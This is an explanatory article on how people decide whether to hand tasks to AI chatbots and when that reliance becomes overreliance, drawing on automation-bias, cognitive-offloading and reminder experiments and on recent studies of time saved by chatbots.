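# How people decide when to hand a problem to an AI chatbot, and when they rely on it too much

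## What delegation and overreliance mean

Chatbots, of which ChatGPT is the best known, are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks that people type in ordinary language. They run on large language models, systems that have learned to produce text from vast amounts of existing text. People give chatbots work they could not do alone, as well as much that they could. Psychologists and computer scientists study why people hand over problems they could solve themselves, and when that choice turns out badly. They draw on about thirty years of research on pilots, plant operators and forecasters who worked with older machines.

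Suppose a woman has three receipts, for $48, $27 and $36, and needs the total for an expense form. She could add them in her head, but she pastes the figures into a chatbot, gets 111, and writes that on the form. She has decided whether to ask the chatbot and whether to accept its answer, and either decision can be sound when the other is not. If she had sixty receipts, it would be sensible to ask but careless to copy the total without quickly checking that the chatbot had included them all. With only three, she could check the answer carefully and still have had no good reason to ask.

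### Asking and accepting

Delegation means giving a task, or part of one, to an AI assistant instead of doing it oneself. It comes in degrees. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), an experiment on AI advisers, distinguished between consulting an adviser, letting it draft a message for review, and letting it act on one's behalf. Participants could also decline the AI's help, an option that many experiments leave out.

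Reliance is what a person does with an AI, such as asking it for help or following its advice. Trust, as Lee and See defined it in their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, is the attitude that another agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust makes reliance more likely, but an operator may trust a machine and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. People also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do.

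*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) takes as standard a definition of overreliance as either adopting a system's output when it is wrong or delegating when delegation is undesirable. This definition includes the decision to ask. In terms of the person's interests, overreliance is asking or following the AI when doing the task oneself, or checking the answer, would have served better. Underreliance is not asking, or not following, when doing so would have served better.

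Many experimenters use narrower definitions. In the 22 experimental papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, overreliance means accepting incorrect advice and underreliance means rejecting correct advice.

| | The person follows the AI | The person does not follow the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **The AI is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

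Every cell describes a case where the chatbot has already given an answer. The woman with three receipts counts as a success in the top-left cell, and so does anyone who asks a chatbot for something they would have finished sooner alone. People who never ask are left out, even if asking would have prevented a serious mistake. The top-left cell is also ambiguous. Raees and Papangelis note that agreement with the AI does not show whether the advice changed anything, since the person may have had the same answer all along.

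The narrowness comes largely from how researchers design their experiments. Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Passing the Buck to AI* that most experiments show the AI's suggestion automatically, before or after the participant answers, and then count how often the participant agrees or switches. In their own study, 810 participants judged whether statements about food were facts or myths, and could choose to see ChatGPT's verdict and its explanation. People with a stronger tendency to leave decisions to others were more likely to look at the verdict and spent less time on the explanation. This is a correlation, but the people readiest to ask may also be among the least inclined to check.

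Some evidence suggests that different factors drive the decision to delegate and the decision to rely. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, distinguishes automation that is always on from automation a person chooses to switch on. When it is always on, the machine's accuracy and the difficulty of the task both affect how much people depend on it. A small body of research suggests that neither affects the decision to switch a machine on, which depends instead on trust combined with self-confidence. If chatbots work the same way, an experiment that shows everyone the AI's answer cannot show why people choose to ask for it.

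Reflexive delegation is turning to the AI without weighing whether it helps with the task at hand. The closest older idea is a failure to recognise that both the manual and the automated option are available, which *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists as a cause of bad choices about machines. The same work lists misjudging how useful each option is as a separate cause. The woman with the receipts might never have thought of adding the numbers herself, or she might have considered it and wrongly thought the chatbot would be quicker. Her keystrokes would be the same in either case. Reflexive delegation is not always overreliance, since an accountant who sends every long column to a machine out of habit may be well served by it.

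### Three standards for judging a delegation

Whether delegating helped someone depends on the measure, such as whether the answer was correct, whether the person saved time and effort, or whether they kept or gained a skill.

Delegating the receipts clearly succeeds on correctness, since 111 is right and current chatbots can easily do a sum like this. It looks worse on time. If she could add the figures in eight seconds, but opening the chatbot, pasting and reading take twenty, she has lost twelve seconds and may well believe she saved some. An adult who has added numbers all her life loses no skill by skipping one sum. A nine-year-old who does the same with homework gets an equally correct answer but misses the practice, which was the homework's only purpose.

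Fan, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction* that AI help can raise performance on a task while weakening the mental work that produces durable learning, meaning knowledge and skill that remain when the AI is gone. They think handing over a one-off task of low value and low stakes can be a sensible use of limited mental resources. Their concern is with delegation when the person is supposed to be learning.

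Ibrahim and colleagues compare chatbots with calculators. One can argue that losing speed at mental arithmetic matters little, because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. But people use chatbots for writing, judgement and critical reasoning, where the chatbots are not yet reliably right, and a person whose critical reasoning has weakened is also worse at spotting a bad answer. The argument is plausible, though it doesn't establish how fast such skills fade or whether occasional use is enough to weaken them. Ibrahim and colleagues reserve the word overdependence for the long-run pattern of substituting a machine's output for one's own judgement and learning, whereas overreliance occurs in individual instances.

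### From autopilots to algorithms

Much of the vocabulary predates chatbots. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described the use of automation as people voluntarily turning it on and off, and named several ways it goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to stop monitoring or to make biased decisions. Disuse is failing to use a machine that would have helped, commonly because it has given too many false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for its effects on the people who must work with it.

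Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka had named one source of misuse, automation bias, a year earlier. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) quotes their definition of it as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People take the machine's output as a shortcut and stop looking for other information. The paper opens with a fatal case. In December 1995, the crew of an airliner descending towards Cali, in Colombia, typed part of a beacon's code into the flight computer and picked the first beacon on the list it returned. That beacon was in Bogotá, behind them. The aircraft turned towards it and hit a mountain.

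In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured overreliance in a simulated cockpit. Eighty students tracked a target, watched gauges and followed their position on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. Skitka told these students that the aid could fail but the other instruments never did. On six of a hundred occasions, the aid failed to announce an event. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six events, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, and students followed the recommendation an average of 3.92 times.

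Students in this experiment were less watchful with the aid but more accurate overall, with about 89% of responses correct compared with 84% without it. They did not find the work any easier with the aid. They also underrated it, guessing that about 82% of its recommendations were right when the true figure was 94%. They trusted the aid too little yet followed it too much, which is a reason to doubt that lowering trust would cure overreliance.

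Dzindolet and colleagues found a similar tension between following an aid and choosing to depend on it. Their participants saw photographs of terrain for about three quarters of a second each and judged whether a soldier was hidden there. When participants saw a computer's verdict before answering, they followed it 27% of the time when it was wrong and went against it 13% of the time when it was right. In separate studies, participants answered first and saw the verdict afterwards. They then chose whether their own decisions or the computer's would earn them cafeteria coupons. Even among those who had learned that the computer was far more accurate, 81% chose their own.

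Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the reversal to timing, since an aid that gives its answer after the person does has less chance to bias them. But the studies also measured different behaviour. One measured people's answers slide by slide, while the other measured a single choice about whose work would count, which is much closer to the decision to delegate. The same people could be too slow to hand over a task and too quick to accept an answer once they have it.

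Lee and See brought these strands together under the idea of calibration, the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capability and can lead to misuse, while distrust falls short of it and can lead to disuse. For chatbots, it makes sense to extend the term to how closely any of a person's beliefs about ability, time or effort match the facts, including beliefs about themselves. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which people who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an accurate AI.

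A separate line of research began with memory and attention. In *Cognitive Offloading*, Risko and Gilbert (2016) define offloading as physical action that reduces the mental demands of a task, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a phone reminder. Writing on a notepad or asking a chatbot also fits this definition. In their account, offloading depends on metacognition, meaning a person's judgements about their own thinking, such as how likely they are to remember something or get it right. Fan and colleagues describe a person who brings beliefs and past experience to the task, compares their own ability with what the aid offers, then chooses a strategy and carries it out. The result adjusts the next comparison. Later theories model this comparison explicitly as a weighing of costs and benefits. A person who misjudges their own memory will offload too much or too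 little.

Two well-known experimental programmes then seemed to contradict each other. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to forecast real outcomes, such as how well business-school applicants went on to do. In the first of five studies, some participants watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw how each turned out. All participants then chose whether their bonus for the next ten forecasts would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. The model was the better forecaster in all five studies. But people who had seen its forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it beat a human.

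Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found people leaning the other way. In one experiment 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. Some read that the figure came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants. The measure was weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

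A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. The average was 0.45 when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labeled as human. Someone whose first guess was 143 pounds would move to 152 with the algorithm label and to 149 with the human one. The term "appreciation" may overstate this result. Even with the algorithm label, the average weight was below the 0.5 that people would give one random stranger's guess by averaging it with their own, although this advice was the mean of 415 people's estimates.

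The findings are compatible, as Logg and colleagues explain. Dietvorst and colleagues had people choose between a model and a human forecaster, often themselves, and participants became averse to the model after seeing it fail. Those who had not seen it perform chose the model more often than the human. Logg and colleagues compared two outside advisers and did not show participants any errors. Participants' preference for the algorithm weakened when they had to choose between its estimate and their own.

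Two later meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, suggest that whether people prefer AI or humans depends on context. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) reports on one that covers 163 studies and more than 80,000 people. People preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) found that consumers were slightly averse to AI on average, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but that this varied with context and was changing fast. Someone with three receipts to add up, though, is choosing between an AI and doing the sum themselves, not between an AI and another human.

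### What a chatbot changes

People use AI widely despite the mild aversion to it seen in the laboratory. *Not all AI is created equal* reports that billions of consumers use AI daily through tools like ChatGPT. In October 2026, Fan and colleagues described systems that produce text, code, images and analysis on demand but still sometimes invent facts. *Annie, Are You Okay?*, from September 2026, lists medicine, law, public administration and life planning among the fields where people now take a chatbot's advice.

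Skitka's cockpit aid did one job, and a student could learn within a session roughly how often it failed. A chatbot accepts any task that can be put into words. Lee and See used the term functional specificity for trust that tracks how well a machine performs each function, rather than one opinion of the whole system. Such trust is hard to achieve with a chatbot because all its answers appear in the same window, even though a correct total on an expense form is weak evidence that it will get a question of tax law right. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that a chatbot's versatility can create an illusion of universal competence.

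Fluency also makes wrong answers harder to spot, because they can be worded as confidently as right ones. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the models cannot reliably express how uncertain they are. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), participants relied on about 65% of answers phrased with confidence. Researchers now use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

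The two-by-two table also fits conversation badly. A chatbot's answer may be partly right, or may concern a career or a marriage, where nobody knows the right answer. The person can also object, ask for alternatives and have the chatbot restate its case. According to *Annie, Are You Okay?*, such exchanges can help people rely on AI more appropriately than a fixed explanation does, but they can also lead them into error.

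A chatbot will also take over checking the work if asked. Fan and colleagues describe a learner who has the AI plan an essay, supply the evidence and then assess the draft. They call this metacognitive offloading, which means handing over one's own planning, monitoring and evaluation. The learner may finish sooner and get a better mark without learning anything more about the subject.

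## Theory: delegation as a weighing of costs and benefits

In Risko and Gilbert's account of offloading, people compare their own ability with what an aid offers. One can write that comparison as a formula. Let p be the chance of getting a right answer, V the value of having a right answer instead of a wrong one, and c the time and effort that getting it takes. Delegating is the better choice when

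p(AI) × V − c(AI) > p(self) × V − c(self)

Costs and benefits have to be measured in the same unit, such as seconds of the person's time. If V is 60, the person would give up a minute to have the right answer. The cost of asking includes opening the chatbot, explaining the task and reading the reply. Effort counts too. If someone would spend five extra seconds to avoid mental arithmetic, the effort adds five seconds to the cost of doing the arithmetic.

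### Easy tasks and hard ones

Suppose a diner wants to work out a 15% tip on a $64 bill, and a correct answer is worth 60 seconds of her time. She can do the sum herself in 10 seconds and is right 98% of the time. The AI is right 99% of the time, but asking it takes 25 seconds.

- Doing it herself: 0.98 × 60 − 10 = 48.8
- Asking the AI: 0.99 × 60 − 25 = 34.4

Asking the AI would take her 15 seconds, but its extra accuracy is worth only 0.6 seconds to her. With the same gain in accuracy, a right answer would have to be worth 25 minutes for asking to break even.

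But she acts on what she believes, and she may never have timed herself. If she thinks asking takes 5 seconds, it seems to be worth 54.4, so she asks. She loses about 14 seconds but believes she has saved nearly 6. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) is named after this kind of mistake. She could also misjudge either chance of success, for instance through human projection, the assumption that what is hard for people is hard for an AI.

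Now suppose she has to find out why two sets of accounts disagree, and the right answer is worth 30 minutes of her time. Working alone, she would need 15 minutes and would succeed 70% of the time. Asking the AI takes two minutes, and it succeeds 90% of the time.

- Doing it herself: 0.70 × 1,800 − 900 = 360
- Asking the AI: 0.90 × 1,800 − 120 = 1,500

Misjudging the time it takes to ask by 20 seconds would not change her choice here. Even an AI that was right only 30% of the time would score slightly higher than she would on her own, at 420, because it is so quick. But if the right answer were worth five hours, the 30% AI would score 5,280, while she would score 11,700 on her own.

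### Skill and enjoyment

Doing a task can also make a person better at it. If S is the value of that practice, the right-hand side of the formula becomes p(self) × V − c(self) + S. For the accounts problem, doing it herself would be the better choice only if S exceeded 1,140 seconds, or 19 minutes. That is a lot to gain from one task, but practice that made each of her next twenty such jobs a minute faster would save her 20 minutes.

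S is the hardest term to estimate because the benefit comes later and isn't visible in the answer. In *Relying on reminders could be weakening your memory skills*, Setionago (2026) reports research suggesting that reminders can deprive people of the chance to learn to remember unaided. In *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues (2022) think such fears are overstated because the long-term harm is inferred from short-term evidence. They add that refusing a useful tool also does harm.

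The formula also leaves out whether people like the work. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) cites frameworks in which motivation, difficulty, risk and trust together determine what people will hand over. Difficulty, risk and trust fit roughly into p, V and c, but motivation fits less easily, since someone who enjoys crosswords doesn't count the time spent on them as a cost.

### When checking pays

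Once the AI has answered, the person has to decide whether to check. Checking pays when

chance the AI is wrong × share of errors a check catches × loss from an error > cost of the check

The AI gets the accounts problem wrong 10% of the time. If a check catches 80% of errors and an uncaught error loses her the full 1,800 seconds, checking saves her an average of 0.10 × 0.80 × 1,800 = 144 seconds, before subtracting the time the check takes. A two-minute check is therefore just worthwhile, but a three-minute check is not. If an error would lose her five hours, she could justify up to 24 minutes of checking.

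For the tip, even a perfect check is worth only 0.6 seconds of her time. The obvious way to check is to do the sum herself, which takes 10 seconds, and if she plans to do that anyway, she had no reason to ask the chatbot.

The value of checking depends on how good the person is at spotting errors. A novice who would catch only 20% of the mistakes in the accounts gains 36 seconds from checking, so a two-minute check isn't worth the time, even though novices are the most likely to miss a bad answer. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a formal model of workers who can do a task by hand, delegate it, or delegate it and verify the result. When time is short, workers who would otherwise avoid the AI may no longer be able to do the task by hand. Those who are bad at verifying gain little from trying, so they delegate without checking. This is rational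 for the worker but may be bad for the employer.

### What experiments on memory aids found

Researchers can test whether people choose this way more easily with memory aids than with chatbots, because they can control what people give up to use the aid and how well it works. Sam Gilbert, a psychologist at University College London, has built many experiments around one computer game. Players drag numbered circles in order to the bottom of a box, but have to remember to drag a few special circles to a different side. They can keep the instruction in mind or move a special circle next to the correct side in advance, so that its position reminds them.

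Boldt and Gilbert (2019), in *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading*, had 363 people play from memory and then gave them the chance to move circles in advance. They told 188 players that moving a circle could serve as a reminder and left the other 175 to discover this. Those who were told set reminders for about 53% of the special circles, compared with 39% among the rest, so some people probably failed to use reminders only because they hadn't thought of it. In both groups, players with less confidence in their memory set more reminders, even after Boldt and Gilbert allowed for how well each had remembered. In an earlier experiment that Gilbert and colleagues describe in their review, confidence predicted reminder use even though it was unrelated to accuracy, so people were acting on their beliefs about their memory, whether or not these were true.

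Hu, Luo and Fleming (2019), in *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, put a price on help. Across four experiments, 134 people learned pairs of words, then saw one word of each pair and tried to recall the other. A right answer won 20 points and a wrong one lost 20. On half the trials, they could pay 3 points for a hint, the first two letters of the missing word. In most of the experiments, the hint appeared only if they had saved that pair to the computer earlier. Turning a wrong answer into a right one is a swing of 40 points, so a hint is worth buying when

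40 × increase in the chance of recall > 3

which means an increase of more than 7.5 percentage points.

Participants who could choose which word pairs to save kept 71% to 77% of the hard pairs, whose words were unrelated, and 8% to 15% of the easy ones. Less confident people bought more hints. The correlation between confidence and hints bought ranged from −0.62 to −0.84 in the three experiments that measured confidence, and it was weaker but still present when the researchers controlled for how well people actually remembered the pairs.

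Hu and colleagues explained these choices best with a model in which people expect more from a hint when their own memory is weaker. But the hint did not always help most on the pairs people found hardest. In the first experiment, the researchers estimated that it raised the chance of recall by 65 percentage points for easy pairs and 16 for hard ones, presumably because two letters help more when the words are related. Both gains were well above 7.5 points, so buying a hint was still worthwhile. But feeling unsure, about tax law for example, is evidence only about one's own ability, p(self), and not about p(AI).

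The formula gives both chances equal weight, but people may not. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites work suggesting that people's confidence in themselves affects their reliance on AI more than their confidence in the AI does.

### Too many reminders

These results show that people respond to difficulty and to their own confidence, but not that they weigh the costs and benefits correctly. Gilbert, Bird and colleagues (*Optimal Use of Reminders*, 2020) changed the circle game to measure this. Players earned 10 points for each special circle they remembered unaided. If they used reminders, they earned fewer points per circle, and the number varied from trial to trial. A player who remembers 55% of circles unaided and 100% with reminders averages 5.5 points per circle from memory, so they should refuse reminders at 5 points and accept them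 at 6. Other trials forced players to use one method or the other, which revealed each player's break-even point.

In all three experiments, people chose reminders more often than was optimal, even with money at stake. Reminders cut forgetting from about 45% to about 5%, but people gave up more points for them than the improvement was worth.

Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, show how much of this could come from people misjudging their memory. The 82 players without training had an average break-even point of 6.66 points but switched to reminders at 5.06. Before the game, they expected to remember 47% of the special circles, but they actually remembered 65%. With reminders, they got 97% right. Someone who really remembered 47% would have a break-even point of about 4.9, so these players chose almost correctly for the memory they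 thought they had. By the end, however, they put their memory at 59%, which implies a break-even point of about 6.0. Misjudgement could explain anything from about two fifths of the bias to all of it, depending on which estimate better reflects what they believed while playing.

Another 82 players predicted their score before each of five practice rounds and then saw how they had done. Their bias was half as large. They switched at 6.30 when 7.11 was optimal.

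Other results suggest that self-doubt is not the whole explanation. In the 2020 study, one group became overconfident after easy practice and encouraging feedback. Overconfident people should use too few reminders, yet this group still used too many. In their review, Gilbert and colleagues describe another experiment in which paying people for their performance reduced the bias but did not remove it, and they conclude that people also want to avoid mental effort. *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting* adds that players may have wanted steadier results or feared looking stupid. If so, some of the "bias" is a mistake only for someone who cares only about points. A player who would rather earn slightly less than concentrate harder has a higher c(self).

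Not everyone is biased towards reminders. According to the same review, older adults in one study set more reminders than younger adults but, given their poorer memories, showed no significant bias towards or against reminders. In another study, older adults underrelied on reminders. They overestimated their memory and did not make up for its failures even when they could set reminders.

### Why remembering feels costly

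Gilbert's later model, in *Cognitive offloading is value-based decision making* (2024), offers an explanation of the effort. Short-term memory has room for only a few items, so keeping one there crowds out another. Setting a reminder takes a small movement but almost none of that room. The best strategy depends on the effort and memory each option requires and on how much each item is worth. In simulations, the model offloads more when there is more to remember and when memory is poorer. It also offloads valuable items first, as people did in an experiment that Dupont, Zhu and Gilbert report in *Value-based routing of delayed intentions into brain-based versus external memory stores*.

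The model also reproduces a less obvious finding. In *Influence of the physical effort of reminder-setting on strategic offloading*, Chiu and Gilbert (2023) made reminders more laborious to set. People set fewer of them however much they had to remember, but the drop was largest at intermediate loads. We would expect this if people weigh costs and benefits, because memory is good enough when there is little to remember, and a reminder is worth the extra effort when there is a lot. A small extra cost matters most when the two options are close in value, which is also why a 20-second misjudgement reverses the decision about the tip but not the one about the accounts. The match is some support for the model, though correctly predicting a new result would be stronger support than reproducing a known one.

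### Asking other people

Unlike chatbots, memory aids such as these are almost perfectly reliable. Armitage and Redshaw (2024), in *Can you help me?*, varied the quality of the help. They asked 120 people to memorise the positions of 1, 5 or 10 circles among 60. Participants then watched a video of two players competing at a card-matching game. One player found 15 of the 18 pairs and the other found 3. Back in the memory task, participants could hand the rest of a trial to whichever player was available. The helpers were really computer programs that picked correctly about 83% and 17% of the time, to match the players' scores.

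Participants asked for help on 86% of ten-circle trials and 43% of five-circle trials. They asked the strong helper on 76% of trials and the weak one on 53%. Although the weak helper was wrong five times out of six, asking for its help was not necessarily overreliance. Participants tended to recall what they could before asking, and on ten-circle trials they averaged between six and seven guesses of their own. By then, a blind guess would have succeeded only about one time in ten, so even the weak helper was an improvement.

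Participants' actual scores in the unaided round predicted how often they later asked for help, but the scores they had initially expected did not. Their expectations had been too optimistic: they expected 70% on five-circle trials and got 55%. Armitage and Redshaw think the unaided round probably corrected these beliefs before anyone could ask for help. If so, participants still acted on beliefs about their own ability, but the researchers had measured those beliefs before they changed.

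### Habit as a rival explanation

Reflexive delegation may be a habit. On this account, a familiar cue, such as a column of figures or an empty text box, leads people to ask the chatbot without weighing costs and benefits, and each satisfactory answer strengthens the habit. Defaults and easy access make the cues more common. For example, an assistant button inside an email program can prompt requests from people who would not have opened a separate chatbot.

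Fan and colleagues describe how a fluent answer could encourage learners to ask again if they never start monitoring their own thinking. In Shaw and Nave's Tri-System Theory, which treats AI as a third system of thought beside intuition and deliberation, people can also bypass their own reasoning.

Some of the reminder experiments fit the habit account. Gilbert and colleagues describe one in which players first had to use either reminders or memory. When the players were then given a free choice, they tended to continue with the same method. Most of Boldt and Gilbert's players also settled on one strategy and stuck with it. In a study of children, those under nine knew that three items were harder to remember than one, yet set reminders equally often for both.

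None of this proves that people choose without weighing costs and benefits. When the experimenter made players use reminders, the players also learned how well reminders work, and someone facing ten nearly identical rounds has little reason to reconsider in each one. Habit can also look like weighing. A person may have learned by association that reminders help in difficult rounds, and so set more of them in those rounds without thinking about memory. But such learning cannot easily explain why confidence predicted reminder use when confidence was unrelated to accuracy.

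A habit can also be sensible, because weighing the options takes time. Suppose comparing them takes 5 seconds, and nine in ten of a person's tasks are like the accounts problem. Always asking loses 14.4 seconds on the tenth task, or about 1.4 seconds per task on average, which is less than the 5 seconds needed to compare the options each time. If nine in ten tasks are instead like the tip, always asking loses about 13 seconds per task, so it is better to stop and compare. A habit that served someone well on hard work can therefore waste time when they carry it over to easy work.

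### How to tell weighing from habit

| Change | If people weigh | If habit triggers the request |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people the AI has become much slower | They stop asking about easy tasks at once | They stop only after many slow replies |
| Show people their true speed and accuracy | They move towards the better option | They change little |
| Give people a run of hard tasks, then easy ones | They ask less once the tasks are easy | They go on asking |
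| Move the AI button somewhere equally easy to reach | They ask as often as before | They ask less for a while |

Timing should also help distinguish weighing from habit. People who weigh costs and benefits have to look at the problem first, and they should hesitate longest when the options seem about equally good. People acting from habit may paste the problem into the chatbot before reading it.

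Adding an extra click before people can reach the AI is a weaker test, because requests should fall whether people weigh their options or act out of habit. But a one-second click should change the decision of someone who weighs the options only when they are within a second of each other. A large drop in requests among people who believe the AI will save them several minutes would point to habit.

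The circle game itself may encourage players to weigh costs and benefits. On every trial of the points version, they are shown a choice between memory and reminders, with the points for each. People with a bill to split and a phone in hand are not usually shown such a choice. Boldt and Gilbert came closer to everyday life by leaving half their players to think of reminders themselves, but even those players had just practised moving the circles around.

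Dislike of effort also makes the theory hard to test. Suppose someone asks the AI for a sum they could do in 10 seconds, knowing that asking takes 25. They may be acting from habit, or they may dislike arithmetic enough to spend an extra 15 seconds avoiding it. If researchers infer the dislike from the request, they can make any request fit the theory. They would need to measure the dislike separately, for example by finding out beforehand how long the person would wait to avoid doing a sum.

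## Experiments on choosing whether to ask the AI

In the reminder experiments, players could see on the screen what they would give up to get help, but people who turn to a chatbot have to guess how much time and effort asking will take. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, a team led from Stanford University describes three experiments on those guesses, with 2,691 participants in the United States. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

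The researchers wrote 24 short tasks, an easy and a harder version of each of twelve questions. The easy arithmetic problem was 27 + 56, and the harder one was a sum of seven numbers. Other pairs asked for one Olympic medallist or five, and for a one-sentence or a five-sentence review of a water bottle. People could do any of the tasks alone in under five minutes. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, and appeared just below the answer box.

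### How often people asked

In the first study, 498 people did four tasks each and could choose whether to use the chatbot. They used it on 47% of tasks (38% of the easy ones and 57% of the harder ones). By comparison, a separate sample read the tasks and said whether they would prefer to do each one alone or with an AI's help. They chose AI for 33% of tasks (20% of the easy ones and 46% of the harder ones).

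The gap was large on some of the simplest questions. On five of them, an average of 2.3% of the separate sample chose AI, but between 21% and 54% of the people doing the tasks used it. More than half used the chatbot to name another word for "enjoy", and about a fifth used it to work out what day it will be in two days if today is Monday.

The comparison does not fully support the researchers' conclusion that people do not realise how much they use AI on simple tasks. The separate sample stated a preference rather than predicting what they would do with a chatbot in front of them, and nobody's answer was compared with their own behaviour. A single prompt also counted as using AI, although someone who thought of a synonym and then asked the chatbot for a better one might have described that as working independently. One participant typed "Is Simone Biles an Olympic medalist?", which suggests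 they already had an answer and wanted to check it. Others wrote their own summary of a passage and asked the chatbot to comment. It is unclear how much of the 14-point gap comes from such checking.

The researchers suggest that the gap may have been wider on easy tasks because some people always ask the AI, and do so mindlessly. About 17.5% of participants used the chatbot on all four tasks, and 20.7% never used it. When the researchers left out both groups, the remaining participants still used AI more than the separate sample had predicted, but the gap was no longer reliably larger on easy tasks.

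The researchers found no relationship between how often people used the chatbot and their need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking. People with a more favourable attitude to AI used it more.

### Expected and actual savings

In the second study, 600 people predicted how much time and effort the tasks would take. Everyone made predictions for working alone. Some also made them for working with an AI, and the others for working with a highly intelligent fellow participant. A sample of 1,001 people, 307 of whom had also made predictions, then did the tasks. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with the chatbot, and those with the chatbot had to send it at least one prompt. If people had chosen for themselves, those who found a task hard would have been more likely to ask the AI, which would have made it look slower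 than it is.

After each task, participants rated their effort from 1 to 7 on several questions, such as how hard they had to work and how stressed they felt.

| | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| **Time alone** | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| **Time with AI** | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| **Time saved** | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| **Effort alone** | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| **Effort with AI** | 1.76 | 1.74 |
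| **Effort saved** | 0.90 | 0.62 |

People overestimated how much time and effort the chatbot would save. They knew roughly how long they would take alone, but working with the chatbot took twice as long as they expected. They correctly predicted how little effort working with the chatbot would take, but expected working alone to feel harder than it did. The chatbot saved about two thirds as much effort as they expected and about 13% as much time, and the time saving was too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

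On easy tasks, people took 60.2 seconds alone and 70.2 seconds with the chatbot. Given the overall average, they must have finished the harder tasks about 20 to 25 seconds faster with it.

People using the chatbot spent most of their time on their own work, with 48.7 seconds getting to the prompt and 37.6 seconds reading and using the reply. Those who pasted in the instructions finished in 66 seconds on average, compared with 102 for the rest, so writing a prompt seems to take up a large part of the time.

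*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by the same team, reports an earlier version of the experiment. GPT-4o took only about three seconds to reply, so a faster model would save people very little time on tasks like these, though one that gave shorter answers might save them some reading. Yu and colleagues timed prompting from the chatbot's first message, so the prompting time probably includes reading the task, which people working alone also had to do.

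The companion study had 1,237 participants and slightly different tasks. People expected AI to save them 68.5 seconds, but it saved no measurable time overall. It saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks and made no reliable difference on the easy ones. The evidence that the chatbot slows down easy tasks by 10 seconds is therefore weaker than the evidence that it doesn't speed them up.

Using AI went especially badly on one logic problem, in which participants read an argument about rain, sun and a rainbow and had to construct a similar one about a pot of water on a stove. They expected AI to save them more than two minutes, but those who used it took nearly two minutes longer than those who worked alone. GPT-4o tended to answer with long passages of formal logic, and participants spent far longer making sense of the replies than writing the prompts.

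Yu and colleagues found that people who used AI often were no better than others at predicting how much time it would save. They suggest that people may mistake ease for speed, since the chatbot lowered effort by 0.61 points but did not save time overall. This is plausible, but the people making the predictions had not just used the chatbot, so they would have had to rely on memories of using AI elsewhere. People who disliked thinking expected to save more time. In the larger study, though, that result combined predictions about help from an AI and help from another person, so it may reflect hopes about help in general.

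### When a slower method is worth using

Losing 10 seconds on an easy task can still be worthwhile if the chatbot saves enough effort. The chatbot reliably reduced effort on 17 of the 24 tasks, so at least five of those were easy. But nobody had to say how much avoiding effort was worth to them, so we can't tell from this experiment how many people would give up 10 seconds to avoid it.

Accuracy is a less convincing reason to use AI. Before comparing times, the researchers removed wrong and careless answers, which were 4.7% of the answers from people working alone and 2.3% of those from people using AI. If AI improves accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, a right answer has to be worth about seven minutes of someone's time to justify losing 10 seconds, and few people would value the name of an Olympic medallist that much.

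The illusion also explains less about people's choices than one might think. The researchers' figures for easy tasks imply that people expected AI to save them nearly 40 seconds on average. Yet the same people said they would rather do 80% of the easy tasks themselves. A minority who expected very large savings may have pulled up the average. If not, many people expected to save time and still turned down the help, so something besides time mattered to them. Some participants in the third study said they wanted to use their own brains, and one said that using AI felt like cheating.

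### One request leads to another

The third study tested whether using the chatbot teaches people that it is slow on simple tasks. Of the 592 participants, some first had to do two tasks with the chatbot, others had to do two alone, and a control group filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use the chatbot. Those who had started with the chatbot used it on 44.5% of these tasks, and those who had started alone used it on 27.7%. The group that started alone did not use the chatbot less than the control group did, so the difference came from having used the chatbot.

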